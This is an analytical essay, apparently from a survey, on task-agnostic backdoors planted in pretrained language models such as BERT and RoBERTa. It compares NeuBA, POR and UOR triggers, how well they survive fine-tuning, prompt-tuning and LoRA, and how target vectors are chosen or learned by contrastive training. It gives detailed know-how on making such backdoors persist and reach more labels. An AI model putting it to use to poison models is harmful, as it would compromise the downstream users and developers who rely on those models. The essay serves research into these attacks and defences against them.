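One result from the UOR experiments seems to contradict the Amazon result. Du and colleagues planted six POR-1 triggers in BERT and fine-tuned it for three epochs to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews. The success rate averaged over triggers (T-ASR) was 99.6%, compared with 10.0% for a clean model. They list the Yelp training set at 585,000 reviews, which is more than it took to neutralise POR on Amazon.

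They probably did not use all of the Yelp data. They never state in the paper that they did, and their accuracies suggest that they used samples. All 28 Yelp accuracies, across three models and three tuning methods, are multiples of 0.02 percentage points (65.02%, 64.52% and so on), as they would be with a test set of 5,000 reviews. With the 50,000 test reviews that they list, accuracy could vary in steps of 0.002 points, and about half of the published figures would end in an odd digit. If they cut the training set in the same proportion, they trained on 58,500 different reviews, fewer than half of the 128,000 at which most triggers weakened in the Amazon experiment.

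The measures also differ. Du and colleagues insert each trigger three times, so a trigger could score 100% even if its $E$ had risen from 1 to 3 on every text. Their task has five labels, while the Amazon task has two. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries for which they list 504,000 training texts, POR-1 reached only 53.8%. Forgetting could explain this, but DBpedia has 14 labels and they planted 15 triggers for it, so the cause is unclear.

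The Yelp figure is therefore weak evidence against the Amazon result. To settle this, someone would have to fine-tune POR and UOR models on increasing amounts of the same data and report $E$ for each.

### Rare words and common words

Kurita and colleagues argued for rare triggers partly because they thought fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word such as "the". Two studies from 2021 tested this and reached different conclusions.

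Zhang and colleagues sorted BERT's tokens into four levels by their distance from the fine-tuning data. Level 1 contained the tokens that occur in the data. They then linked each token to the 500 tokens with the most similar embeddings, so that level 2 contained the neighbours of level 1, and so on. They planted NeuBA backdoors with six random tokens from each level. Triggers from level 1 had a much lower success rate than the others, below 20% on the Enron spam data. The further a trigger was from the data, the higher its success rate and the less that rate varied. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a trigger appears in clean training texts, fine-tuning directly changes its link to the target vector.

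Shen and colleagues chose nine words that occur in their 8,000 Amazon reviews with very different frequencies, from "the" down to "useful", and planted all nine in one model.

| Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | $E$ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 40,124 ("the") | 1.72 |
| 15,937 | 2.81 |
| 8,055 | 4.29 |
| 3,959 | 4.13 |
| 2,040 | 2.52 |
| 1,022 | 2.52 |
| 512 | 2.69 |
| 256 | 3.16 |
| 128 ("useful") | 3.46 |

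The most common word made the strongest trigger, and the rest show no clear trend. Shen and colleagues conclude that frequency may not matter.

The two results can be reconciled because the model outputs the attacker's vector only when "the" is unusually frequent. The word occurs about five times in an average review, and Shen and colleagues found that a few occurrences do not activate the backdoor. When planting it, they inserted each trigger five times per text and trained the model to process clean texts, which are full of "the", normally. The model therefore learned to respond to a surplus of the word. Such a surplus is rare in clean reviews, so fine-tuning on them provides little training signal to remove that response.

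The two groups also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues inserted each trigger once. The nine common words have a mean $E$ of 3.0, so a single insertion would often have failed. The obscure words that Shen and colleagues tested in a separate model had a mean of 2.4, and their short, meaningless tokens 2.2, so common words were somewhat weaker in this study too. The ranking within the table is also unreliable evidence about the effect of word frequency, because each word had its own target vector, and another of their experiments suggests that the vector influences $E$ more than the word's embedding does.

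Fine-tuning can weaken a trigger more when the word bears on the task. Shen and colleagues planted six sentiment words and three neutral ones in another model and again fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews. "Bad" ended with an $E$ of 14.8, which means that it would have to make up about one word in eight of an average review to change the label. "Great" ended with 8.4. The neutral words had values between 2.1 and 4.3, even though all three were more common than "bad". Within each group of sentiment words, rarer words had a lower $E$, down to 2.6 for "disappointed". Fine-tuning for sentiment must change how the model processes these words, with larger changes for words it sees more often.

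Even the 14.8 may overstate how much of the backdoor remained, because fifteen copies of "bad" could make a clean model label a favourable review as negative. Testing the same insertions on a clean model would show how much of the effect comes from the word's ordinary meaning.

### Freezing the model

Strict prompt-tuning never changes the encoder's weights, so in the toy model the detecting unit and its vector $u$ stay as the attacker left them. The encoder processes the user's trained vectors together with the text, so these vectors can still influence the output for a triggered text, but they cannot overwrite the link between trigger and target.

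Wei and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompt-tuning. They planted a POR backdoor in RoBERTa and adapted the model to AG News, a task with four news topics, using training sets of increasing size. As the training set grew, the backdoor's success rate fell gradually with fine-tuning but stayed high with prompt-tuning. They also plotted the models' outputs for triggered texts after training on 6,000 examples. The prompt-tuned model's outputs were close to the attacker's vector, whereas the fine-tuned model's were already far from it. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can evidently move the outputs far from the attacker's vector before the backdoor stops working.

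This comparison covers one attack, one model and one task, but a second group found the same contrast with backdoors made for a known task. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) poisoned BERT using IMDb reviews, then adapted it to SST-2 with clean data. Besides prompt-tuning, they tried LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, and two versions of P-tuning. The first trains vectors in the input, and the second does so at every layer. The table gives the attack success rates.

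| Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| Sentence structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.8% |

The gap was widest in LLaMA, a larger text-generating model. The fixed sentence succeeded in 14.2% of cases after full fine-tuning and in 100% with each of the other four methods. The results for sentence structure may be weaker because the trigger structure can occur in the clean training data, which gives fine-tuning a chance to correct the model's response to it.

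Freezing the original weights does not always fully preserve a backdoor. Both versions of P-tuning freeze them, but in RoBERTa the backdoor's average success rate was 90.4% with the first version and 58.8% with the second. Zhao, Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to the second version's larger number of trainable parameters. Wei and colleagues put that number at 0.1% to 3% of the parameters trained in fine-tuning, compared with 0.01% for the first version. The second version adds vectors at every layer, which can change the computation much more than the first version's vectors in the input.

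The success rate also depended on the data the attacker used to poison LLaMA. Under LoRA, it averaged 99.5% with the user's own dataset and 90.3% with a stand-in. Cui and colleagues tested two methods that help a model retain old tasks while it learns new ones: freezing part of the model and mixing old examples into the new training data. They found that these methods also help the model retain a backdoor.

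## What fixed vectors and hand-picked words cannot do

A trigger can survive fine-tuning and still be useless to an attacker because it produces the wrong label. Each label has its own region in the space of output representations, but the attacker has to choose the vectors before the user's fine-tuning creates those regions.

The number of triggers limits how many labels an attacker can target. Each trigger produces one label in a given fine-tuned model, so six triggers can reach at most six of the 14 labels in DBpedia. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* acknowledges that NeuBA, which plants six triggers, is hard to apply to tasks with more labels than triggers, and leaves combinations of triggers to future work.

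Six triggers can fail to cover even two labels. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a NeuBA model on SST-2 five times and reported the success rate of the best trigger for each label. The average was 99.98% for "positive" and 93.05% for "negative", and the standard deviation for "negative" was 13.7 points. These figures fit four runs near 100% and one near 66%, so the attacker probably had no dependable trigger for "negative" in one of the five runs. The results for toxic language and spam show the same pattern.

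### Opposite vectors and two labels

With two labels, a linear head amounts to a single score,

$$s(V)=w\cdot V+b$$

where $w$ is the difference between the head's two rows of weights and $b$ the difference between its two constants. The head predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker who has planted a vector $V$ would like a second vector with the score $-s(V)$, but cannot calculate one without knowing $w$ and $b$. Shen and colleagues propose $-V$ as the best guess. Its score is $-w\cdot V+b$, which differs from the ideal by $2b$.

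For example, let $w = (2, -0.5)$ and $V = (1, 1)$, so that $w\cdot V = 1.5$:

| $b$ | Score at $V$ | Score at $-V$ | Labels reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | −1.2 | both |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | one |

$V$ and $-V$ get different labels exactly when $|w\cdot V|>|b|$. The attacker chooses $V$ but not $w$ or $b$, so using opposite vectors makes different labels more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

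Orthogonal vectors are a weaker choice here. Wei and colleagues write that attackers usually plant several of them to ensure that at least one reaches the label they want. But the vector $(1, -1)$ is orthogonal to $(1, 1)$, and with $b = 0.3$ its score is 2.8, so both vectors produce the same label.

The calculation also assumes that the two outputs stay opposite, but fine-tuning can move them. Du and colleagues reran POR-1 with three triggers, two of which were tied to opposite vectors, and all three produced the same label on a hate-speech task.

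### A staircase and the corners of a cube

Shen and colleagues extended the idea to more labels in two ways. Both methods divide the 768 numbers of the output representation into equal blocks and fill each block with all 1s or all −1s.

POR-1 uses $n$ blocks and $n+1$ triggers. The vector for trigger $j$ is

$$v^{(j)}=(\underbrace{1,\dots,1}_{j-1\ \text{blocks}},\ \underbrace{-1,\dots,-1}_{n-j+1\ \text{blocks}}),\qquad j=1,\dots,n+1$$

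With three blocks, and one number standing for each block, the four vectors form a staircase:

$$(-1,-1,-1)\to(1,-1,-1)\to(1,1,-1)\to(1,1,1)$$

On a cube, this path follows three edges from one corner to the opposite one. Shen and colleagues conjectured that this gradual change would keep the vectors from all falling on the boundary between labels.

POR-2 uses every combination of signs. With $m$ blocks there are $2^m$ vectors, so three blocks give all eight corners of the cube, including those such as $(-1, 1, -1)$ that the staircase misses. This choice assumes that the regions of different labels are spread evenly over the output space.

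For most experiments, Shen and colleagues used eight blocks in POR-1, which gives nine triggers, and three blocks in POR-2, which gives eight. They had found that existing text classification datasets have fewer than eight labels on average. With these settings the two arrangements differ a good deal in how far apart their vectors lie. Two vectors that disagree in $d$ of $n$ blocks have a cosine similarity of

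$$1-\frac{2d}{n}$$

Neighbouring steps of the POR-1 staircase differ in one of their eight blocks, so their similarity is 0.75. Vectors this close are likely to fall in the same region, which wastes triggers. In POR-2, the similarity between any two vectors is 1/3, −1/3 or −1. POR-2 also contains four pairs of opposites, while POR-1 contains only one, the two ends of the staircase.

Corners can miss labels too. Suppose a news classifier reads only two numbers and has the rows $(3, 0)$ for "world", $(-3, 0)$ for "business", $(0, 1)$ for "sport" and $(0, -1)$ for "science". A clean sports story at $(0, 2)$ gets scores of 0, 0, 2 and −2, so the head labels it correctly. But at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ "world" has the highest score, 3, and at the other two corners "business" does, so the four evenly spaced vectors reach only two labels. If the rows were instead $(1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$, $(1, -1)$ and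 $(-1, 1)$, each corner would get its own label.

### How many labels the vectors reached

Shen and colleagues measured coverage, the share of a task's labels that at least one trigger produces. They backdoored and fine-tuned each kind of model ten times and averaged the results. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected coverage if each trigger produced a label chosen independently and uniformly at random. For $k$ labels and $n$ triggers, this is $1-(1-1/k)^n$.

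| Task | Labels | Triggers (POR-1 / POR-2) | POR-1 | POR-2 | Random landing (POR-1 / POR-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 9 / 8 | 75% | 95% | 92% / 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 9 / 8 | 77.5% | 90% | 92% / 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 9 / 8 | 45.6% | 67.8% | 65% / 61% |
| YouTube, more triggers | 9 | 17 / 16 | 58% | 82% | 86% / 85% |

Average coverage is also the chance that the attacker can make the model predict a label picked at random. On average, POR-1 covered three of the four AG News topics, and POR-2 covered nearly all of them. Of the nine YouTube labels, POR-1 covered about four and POR-2 about six. Roughly doubling the number of triggers raised POR-1's coverage to about five labels and POR-2's to between seven and eight.

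These results show that both arrangements leave labels uncovered, and POR-1 leaves more. POR-1 falls well short of the random yardstick in every row, as expected if neighbouring steps often share a label. POR-2 is close to the yardstick. In practice, random vectors would probably do worse than the yardstick, since label regions are unlikely to be equal in size. But Shen and colleagues did not test random vectors, so it is unknown how much the careful placement of the corners adds. They took POR-2's advantage as confirmation that label regions are spread evenly, but the larger distances between its vectors could explain the advantage just as well.

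Coverage is also a lenient measure, because it counts a label if any trigger maps to it, no matter how many insertions that trigger needs or how often it fails. Du and colleagues later applied a stricter threshold to the same two arrangements.

Fixed vectors might still cover labels well if placed differently. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that other placements might do better and call POR-2 only the best choice so far. POR-1 and POR-2 both remain standard test cases, and Zhao and colleagues evaluated their defence against each separately in 2025. An attacker who learns the vectors during training, as in UOR, still has to place them before the user's classification head exists.

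### The same vectors in another model

Du and colleagues also object that fixed vectors do not suit all pre-trained models. The toy head shows how this could happen. Suppose a second model's clean outputs are ten times as large as the first's. Its head can give every clean text the same score as the first model's head does, using weights a tenth of the size, $w = (0.2, -0.05)$, and the same constant, $b = 0.3$. But the attacker's vectors are still $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. They now score 0.45 and 0.15, so they reach only one label instead of the two they reached in the first model.

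Whether opposite vectors work also depends on the direction of the model's clean outputs. These tend to point in a common direction, as they did in the clean BERT that Zhao and colleagues measured. If clean outputs centre on a point $\mu$ and the head's boundary passes through $\mu$, then $b=-w\cdot\mu$. With $w = (2, -0.5)$, a model centred on $(-0.15, 0)$ has $b = 0.3$, and one centred on $(-1, 0)$ has $b = 2$. These are the two cases in the table of scores above, so the same opposite vectors would work in one model and fail in the other.

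The clearest evidence of such a failure comes from image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues planted NeuBA in two versions of VGGNet and fine-tuned each on three two-label tasks. In the plain version, the triggers could produce either label on every task with 100% success. The other version used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations according to their average and spread in the data. In that version, all six triggers produced the same label on two of the tasks. On the third, telling cats from dogs, they could produce either label, but with success rates of only 54% and 80%.

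Zhang and colleagues noticed that the backdoored network's normalisation parameters were much larger than a clean network's. They suspect that the backdoor is stored there and becomes lopsided when the user's data differ from the pre-training data. The result shows that fixed vectors can fail when the architecture changes, but it doesn't carry over directly to text because BERT does not use batch normalisation.

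The evidence is milder for text models. Shen and colleagues planted the all −1 and all +1 vectors, each with its own trigger, in five other architectures and fine-tuned the resulting models on Amazon reviews. The table gives $E$, the mean number of trigger insertions needed to change a label.

| Model | Trigger tied to all −1 | Trigger tied to all +1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| BART | 1.03 | 1.99 |
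| RoBERTa | 1.62 | 3.13 |
| DeBERTa | 2.65 | 2.19 |
| ALBERT | 1.75 | 1.08 |

Both triggers worked in every model, which is evidence against any strong version of the objection. Their strength varied about threefold, and which trigger was stronger depended on the model. Some of that variation may come from the trigger words, since each vector had a different word. $E$ also does not measure whether the two triggers reached different labels, which is the main concern about coverage. In Du and colleagues' reruns, fixed vectors reached more labels in BART than in BERT, but neither kind of fixed vector achieved full coverage in either model.

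The encoder may compensate for some of the mismatch in scale. In Wei and colleagues' poisoned RoBERTa, the outputs matched the attacker's vector only in sign. Training apparently settled on an output the model could produce.

### The word or the vector

If a trigger is weak, the cause could be its word, its vector or both. Shen and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by combining three short, meaningless tokens with three vectors: all −1, all +1, and half −1 and half +1. They planted each of the nine combinations in its own BERT model so that no other trigger could interfere. They then fine-tuned and tested each model ten times on Amazon reviews and compared the mean values of $E$ with t-tests at a significance level of 0.1.

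Changing only the vector made a significant difference more often than changing only the word, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the vector has more influence. They single out one case where the word had an effect, in which two of the tokens gave different results though both were tied to the half-and-half vector.

The vector may matter because some vectors lie closer to the boundary than others. In the toy head with $b = 2$, both $V$ and $-V$ produce the same label, but $V$ lies 1.70 from the boundary and $-V$ only 0.24. A triggered output that falls slightly short of $-V$ could land on the wrong side, so a trigger tied to $-V$ would often need more insertions.

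The test supports the conclusion only tentatively. Three words and three vectors allow nine comparisons of each kind, and at a significance level of 0.1, about one in nine would come out significant by chance. The one significant effect of word choice could therefore be due to chance, though the number of significant results doesn't measure the size of an effect. The ten repetitions also covered only fine-tuning and testing, so a difference between two models could come from chance events when the backdoor was planted rather than from the vector. The test also used only three meaningless tokens and left out words related to the task, such as "bad", which fine-tuning weakened much more.

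By contrast, when one of NeuBA's six triggers did worse than the rest on average, Zhang and colleagues attributed this to its embedding, which they regarded as the main difference between the triggers. But each trigger also had its own target vector, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes. Their later test with common and rare tokens is better evidence that the word matters, at least when it appears in the user's data.

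A comparison of NeuBA and POR shows that the choice of trigger word alone does little to determine whether an attack succeeds. Shen and colleagues tested the same six symbols as triggers in three NeuBA models, including the published one, and in a POR model. With one trigger inserted, the average success rate was 31% to 36% in the NeuBA models and 78% in the POR model. One symbol succeeded 98.7% of the time in the published NeuBA model but 0.8% of the time in a reproduction. Since the symbol was the same, the difference must come from the vectors or the training.

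### Word lists and vocabularies

A hand-picked word also has to suit the model's tokenizer. A rare word that is a single token in BERT's vocabulary may be split into three pieces by another model's tokenizer, and some of those pieces may be common in ordinary text. Unusual symbols can be worse, because some tokenizers replace any character missing from their vocabulary with one shared "unknown" token. If all six symbols on an attacker's list were missing, the model would receive the same input for each, and the attacker would have only one trigger instead of six.

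Researchers choose new trigger words for new models. Zhang and colleagues used lists with no words in common for BERT and RoBERTa. Du and colleagues hand-picked 15 words for each model, and their lists for BERT and BART share only two words, while those for BERT and XLNet share seven. This suggests that hand-picked words are inconvenient in practice, but it does not show that the old lists would have failed on the new models.

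Splitting a trigger word into several tokens often does not weaken the attack, because the attacker trains the model on whatever pieces the tokenizer produces. Shen and colleagues tested nine long English words as triggers, which BERT's tokenizer split into one to nine tokens. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, $E$ ranged from 1.00 to 2.25, with no clear relation to the number of tokens. The best trigger had four tokens and the second best had eight.

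A trigger list can also be reused unchanged. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in BERT and RoBERTa with the same six short triggers. They adapted the POR-poisoned RoBERTa to three tasks, using three methods that freeze the original weights. In all nine combinations of task and method, without a defence, at least one of the six triggers caused an error on every test text that a clean model classified correctly. The average success rate for attacks aimed at a specific label ranged from 91% to nearly 100%.

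At least one experiment contradicts the strong form of the argument that word lists do not transfer. The weaker claim that hand-picked words are seldom the best available for a given model is still plausible. Cheng and colleagues call rare words a suboptimal choice for task-agnostic attacks, but their survey shares authors with the UOR paper and adds no new test. The RoBERTa results cannot settle this either, because the weights were frozen. Almost any planted trigger survives under that condition, probably including a poorly chosen word.

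## Learning the target representations by contrastive training

NeuBA and POR fix the target vectors before training begins, while UOR learns them by training the model under attack. UOR requires only that texts with the same trigger have nearly the same output and that texts with different triggers have outputs far apart. Du and colleagues call this method poisoned supervised contrastive learning (PSCL).

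### Supervised contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder by comparing its outputs for different inputs. It takes one input as the "anchor", pulls the anchor's vector towards those of similar inputs (the "positives") and pushes it away from all the others (the "negatives"). Early versions used no labels, so the only positive for a photograph was an altered copy of it, such as a different crop. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used labels, so that every photograph of the anchor's class became a positive. The loss for anchor $i$ is

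$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the anchor's vector, scaled to length 1 so that the dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity. $P(i)$ is the set of positives, and $A(i)$ contains every input in the batch except the anchor. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near vectors from distant ones. The fraction is a softmax, and the loss is small when the positives make up most of the denominator.

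The gradient of the loss shows the pull and the push separately:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\sum_{p\in P(i)}z_p\Big(q_{ip}-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\Big)+\sum_{n\in N(i)}z_n\,q_{in}\Big]$$

$N(i)$ is the set of negatives and $q_{ia}$ is the softmax share of input $a$. Gradient descent moves $z_i$ towards positives whose share is still too small and away from each negative in proportion to its share. Shares grow exponentially with similarity, so the nearest negatives push hardest. At a temperature of 0.5, a negative with a cosine of 1/3 to the anchor pushes about 14 times as hard as one directly opposite the anchor on the sphere.

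### Alignment and uniformity

Du and colleagues justify their choice of loss by two properties of contrastive learning. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, defined both for the version without labels. Alignment means that the two members of a positive pair have nearby vectors. Uniformity means that the vectors as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. Their measures are

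$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^{2}}$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $y$ form a positive pair, $x$ and $x'$ are two independent draws from the data, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants. Lower is better for both.

Wang and Isola proved that contrastive training pursues both aims at once. As the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

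$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term is smallest when the two vectors in every positive pair are equal. The second, in which $x^-$ is a negative, is smallest when the vectors are uniformly distributed over the sphere, if an encoder can achieve this. No encoder can achieve both on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment maps all altered copies of an input to one vector, and finitely many vectors cannot be uniformly distributed over the sphere.

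According to *Perfectly Balanced* (2022), the loss with labels ideally shrinks each class to one point and places these points equally far apart, whereas the loss without labels ideally spreads the vectors over the whole sphere. UOR uses labels and plants 15 triggers in its largest tests, so at best its outputs gather at 16 points in a space of 768 dimensions. Du and colleagues write that their vectors cover the feature space evenly, but the supporting theory is about the distances between those few points.

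### The two losses in UOR

PSCL needs class labels but no labelled data, because the triggers supply the classes. The attacker starts with a set of ordinary texts, $\mathcal{D}_c$, and makes $n$ copies of it for $n$ triggers. Inserting a different trigger into each copy gives the poisoned sets $\mathcal{D}_{p_1},\dots,\mathcal{D}_{p_n}$. Together with the clean set these make $n+1$ classes, and a text's label is simply the set it comes from. The contrastive loss is

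$$\mathcal{L}_p=-\,\mathbb{E}_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the union of all $n+1$ sets, and $z_i$ is the model's output representation for text $i$, usually the one at CLS. This is the loss of Khosla and colleagues averaged over all anchors. Because the clean texts are a class too, the loss also pushes triggered outputs away from clean ones.

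A second loss keeps the model useful:

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\mathbb{E}_{i\in\mathcal{D}_c}\big(z_i^{c}-z_i^{p}\big)^2$$

For each clean text it compares the output $z_i^{p}$ of the model being poisoned with the output $z_i^{c}$ of a clean copy. POR has a similar loss but also preserves the other tokens' outputs. The attacker trains on the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L}_B=\mathcal{L}_p+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

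Du and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and the temperature to 0.5. They also use $\mathcal{L}_p$ to choose trigger words. Defenders have also used this loss.

### Four classes on a sphere

With three triggers, there are four classes. In an example with two texts from each class, every anchor has one positive and six negatives. The vectors have length 1, and the temperature is 0.5.

If all eight vectors coincide, every dot product is 1, the positive gets one seventh of the total, and the loss is $\ln 7 = 1.95$. Now let the two texts of each class coincide while the four classes sit at the corners of a regular simplex, the shape in which all corners are equally far apart. For four corners this is a regular tetrahedron, and the cosine between any two corners is −1/3. The loss for every anchor is

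$$-\ln\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+6e^{-2/3}}=-\ln\frac{7.39}{7.39+3.08}=0.35$$

Other arrangements fall in between. In every row below except the first, the two texts in each class have the same representation, and the classes differ only in where that representation lies.

| Arrangement of the four classes | Average cosine between classes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 1 | 1.95 |
| Two classes at a point, two at the opposite point | −1/3 | 1.12 |
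| The POR-1 staircase with three blocks | −1/9 | 0.66 |
| All at right angles | 0 | 0.59 |
| Regular simplex | −1/3 | 0.35 |

The second row has the same average cosine as the simplex but more than three times the loss. Wang and Isola point out that any arrangement centred on zero minimises the average dot product, even a very uneven one. Uneven arrangements have a higher contrastive loss because, with its exponentials, one very close pair adds more to the loss than several distant pairs take away. The staircase also does worse than right angles because its neighbouring steps are close together.

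An attacker could also write down a simplex by hand. For example, four of the eight POR-2 corners, $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, form a regular tetrahedron. Du and colleagues compared UOR with NeuBA, POR-1 and POR-2 but not with a fixed simplex, so their results don't separate the benefit of even spacing from that of learning the vectors.

Even spacing also matters less as the number of triggers grows. With $n$ triggers and the clean class, the cosine between any two corners is $-1/n$. For 15 triggers, this is −0.07, or an angle of 94 degrees, while NeuBA's vectors are already 90 degrees apart. Any large advantage over NeuBA in that setting probably has another cause.

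One possible explanation is that the learned vectors adapt to the model. $\mathcal{L}_p$ depends only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. $\mathcal{L}_c$ keeps the clean representations where the model already puts ordinary text, and training positions the triggered representations around them. In a model whose clean outputs point in another direction, the triggered representations would end up elsewhere.

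### When training produces a simplex

Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the supervised loss reaches its minimum only if each class collapses to a single point and these points form a regular simplex centred on zero. The theorem applies when the classes are equal in size, the vectors all have the same length, there is at most one more class than the space has dimensions, and the encoder is flexible enough to put any training text anywhere.

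The result is not obvious, because the loss compares texts only within a batch. A simplex generally does not minimise the loss for a batch with five texts from one class and two from each of two others. Graf and colleagues therefore had to add up the loss over all possible batches. As a check, they minimised this total numerically for three classes of four points each on a circle and reached 12.12016, compared with a theoretical minimum of 12.12015.

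UOR easily satisfies the conditions on class size and dimension. All the poisoned sets are copies of the clean one, so the classes are equal in size, and 768 dimensions allow up to 769 classes.

The classes must be equal in size to be evenly spaced. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026) proved in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning* that the loss has a single best arrangement, apart from rotations, at any temperature and with any finite number of texts. When the sizes differ, each class still collapses to a point, but the angle between two classes depends on their sizes, and small classes end up closer together. If an attacker poisoned only a small part of the corpus, the triggers' vectors would be close together and less likely to reach different labels.

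UOR may not meet the condition on length. Du and colleagues define $z_i$ as the output representation and do not mention scaling it. Wang and Isola warn that without a fixed length, an encoder can make the softmax arbitrarily sharp by lengthening its vectors. In the example with four classes, doubling every length multiplies the dot products by four. The loss falls from 0.35 to 0.0001 for the simplex and from 0.59 to 0.002 for right angles. The simplex is still better, but hardly any loss remains to push the classes from right angles to the simplex. Real output vectors can be much longer than those in the example. A vector with 768 entries of 1 or −1, like POR's targets, has a length of about 28. If Du and colleagues trained on unscaled outputs, the classes would still separate, but there is little theoretical reason to expect a regular simplex.

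The flexibility condition never holds exactly. Graf and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten classes and got a loss of 824.73, very close to the minimum of 824.49, but the class centres were clearly closer together than in a simplex. The network's last step turns negative numbers into zeros, and two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine. In UOR, $\mathcal{L}_c$ imposes a similar restriction by preventing the clean texts from moving freely.

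These theorems describe the texts used in training, but an attacker needs new texts with the trigger to map to the same point. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that a model can minimise the loss without collapsing the classes on new data. However, the minimiser with the smallest weights does collapse them, as do the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. This suggests that the classes will also collapse on new texts. Du and colleagues' plots of BERT's outputs, which show a separate cluster for each trigger, are consistent with this.

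### Clean texts between two losses

Class collapse is a defect for most developers. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* that it erases differences within a class that a later task may need. They prevent it by mixing in a second loss that treats each input as its own class, and they derive how much of it is enough.

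$\mathcal{L}_p$ includes the clean set as one of its classes, so it draws clean texts together like any other class. An attacker wants triggered texts to collapse, but if the clean texts collapsed too, any head would give them all the same label and the model would be worthless. $\mathcal{L}_c$ counters this by holding the clean texts where they were, so the two losses cannot both reach their minimum.

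The conflict hinders the attacker little, as the example with four classes shows. Zhao and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.64 between clean texts in an unmodified BERT. Suppose $\mathcal{L}_c$ keeps the cosine between the two clean texts at 0.64, and the three triggered classes occupy the other corners of a simplex around them.

| | Clean texts collapsed | Clean texts kept apart |
|---|---|---|
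| Loss for a clean anchor | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Loss for a triggered anchor | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Average over the four classes | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Almost all of the extra loss comes from the clean anchors. The triggered texts can still collapse and stay well apart from everything else, so training can leave the clean texts uncollapsed and keep nearly all of the backdoor. The published results are consistent with this. Across 11 classification tasks, Du and colleagues' poisoned BERT models were never more than 1.5 percentage points less accurate on clean text than an unmodified BERT.

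### Why even spread helps but guarantees nothing

If the triggers' vectors are spread out, the user's classification head may assign them different labels. The likelihood depends on where the boundary between labels lies.

Take the tetrahedron again, with clean texts clustered around $\mu=(1,1,1)$ and one trigger at each of the other three corners. As before, a head with two labels has the score $w\cdot z+b$, and its boundary passes through the middle of the clean texts if $b=-w\cdot\mu$. Here are two such heads, for which a score above zero means "positive":

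| | $w=(2,-1,-1)$, $b=0$ | $w=(2,1,1)$, $b=-4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text at $(1.2, 1, 1)$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clean text at $(0.8, 1, 1)$ | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Trigger at $(1,-1,-1)$ | 4 | −4 |
| Trigger at $(-1,1,-1)$ | −2 | −6 |
| Trigger at $(-1,-1,1)$ | −2 | −6 |

Both heads give these clean texts the same scores. With the first head, the attacker can produce either label, but with the second, all three triggers produce "negative".

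If the boundary is equally likely to face in any direction, the risk is easy to calculate. All $n$ triggers share a label exactly when the clean centre has either the highest or the lowest score of the $n+1$ corners. The corners of a simplex are interchangeable, so the probability is

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

This is 50% for three triggers, 29% for six and 12.5% for 15. Vectors at right angles to each other and to the clean centre would do equally well, because centring such a set on zero and rescaling it gives a simplex. In this simple model, the attacker gains from having several well-separated triggers, and the exact shape they form makes no difference.

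The model leaves out fine-tuning, which moves the representations as well as the boundary. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) tracked these movements on clean data in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*. In the last layer of BERT-base, fine-tuning increased the distance from every label's cluster to its nearest neighbour. The clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, but largely kept their relative positions. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that the wider gaps allow more classifiers to fit the data equally well. If so, the user's data constrains the boundary even less far from the clean texts, where UOR puts the triggered ones.

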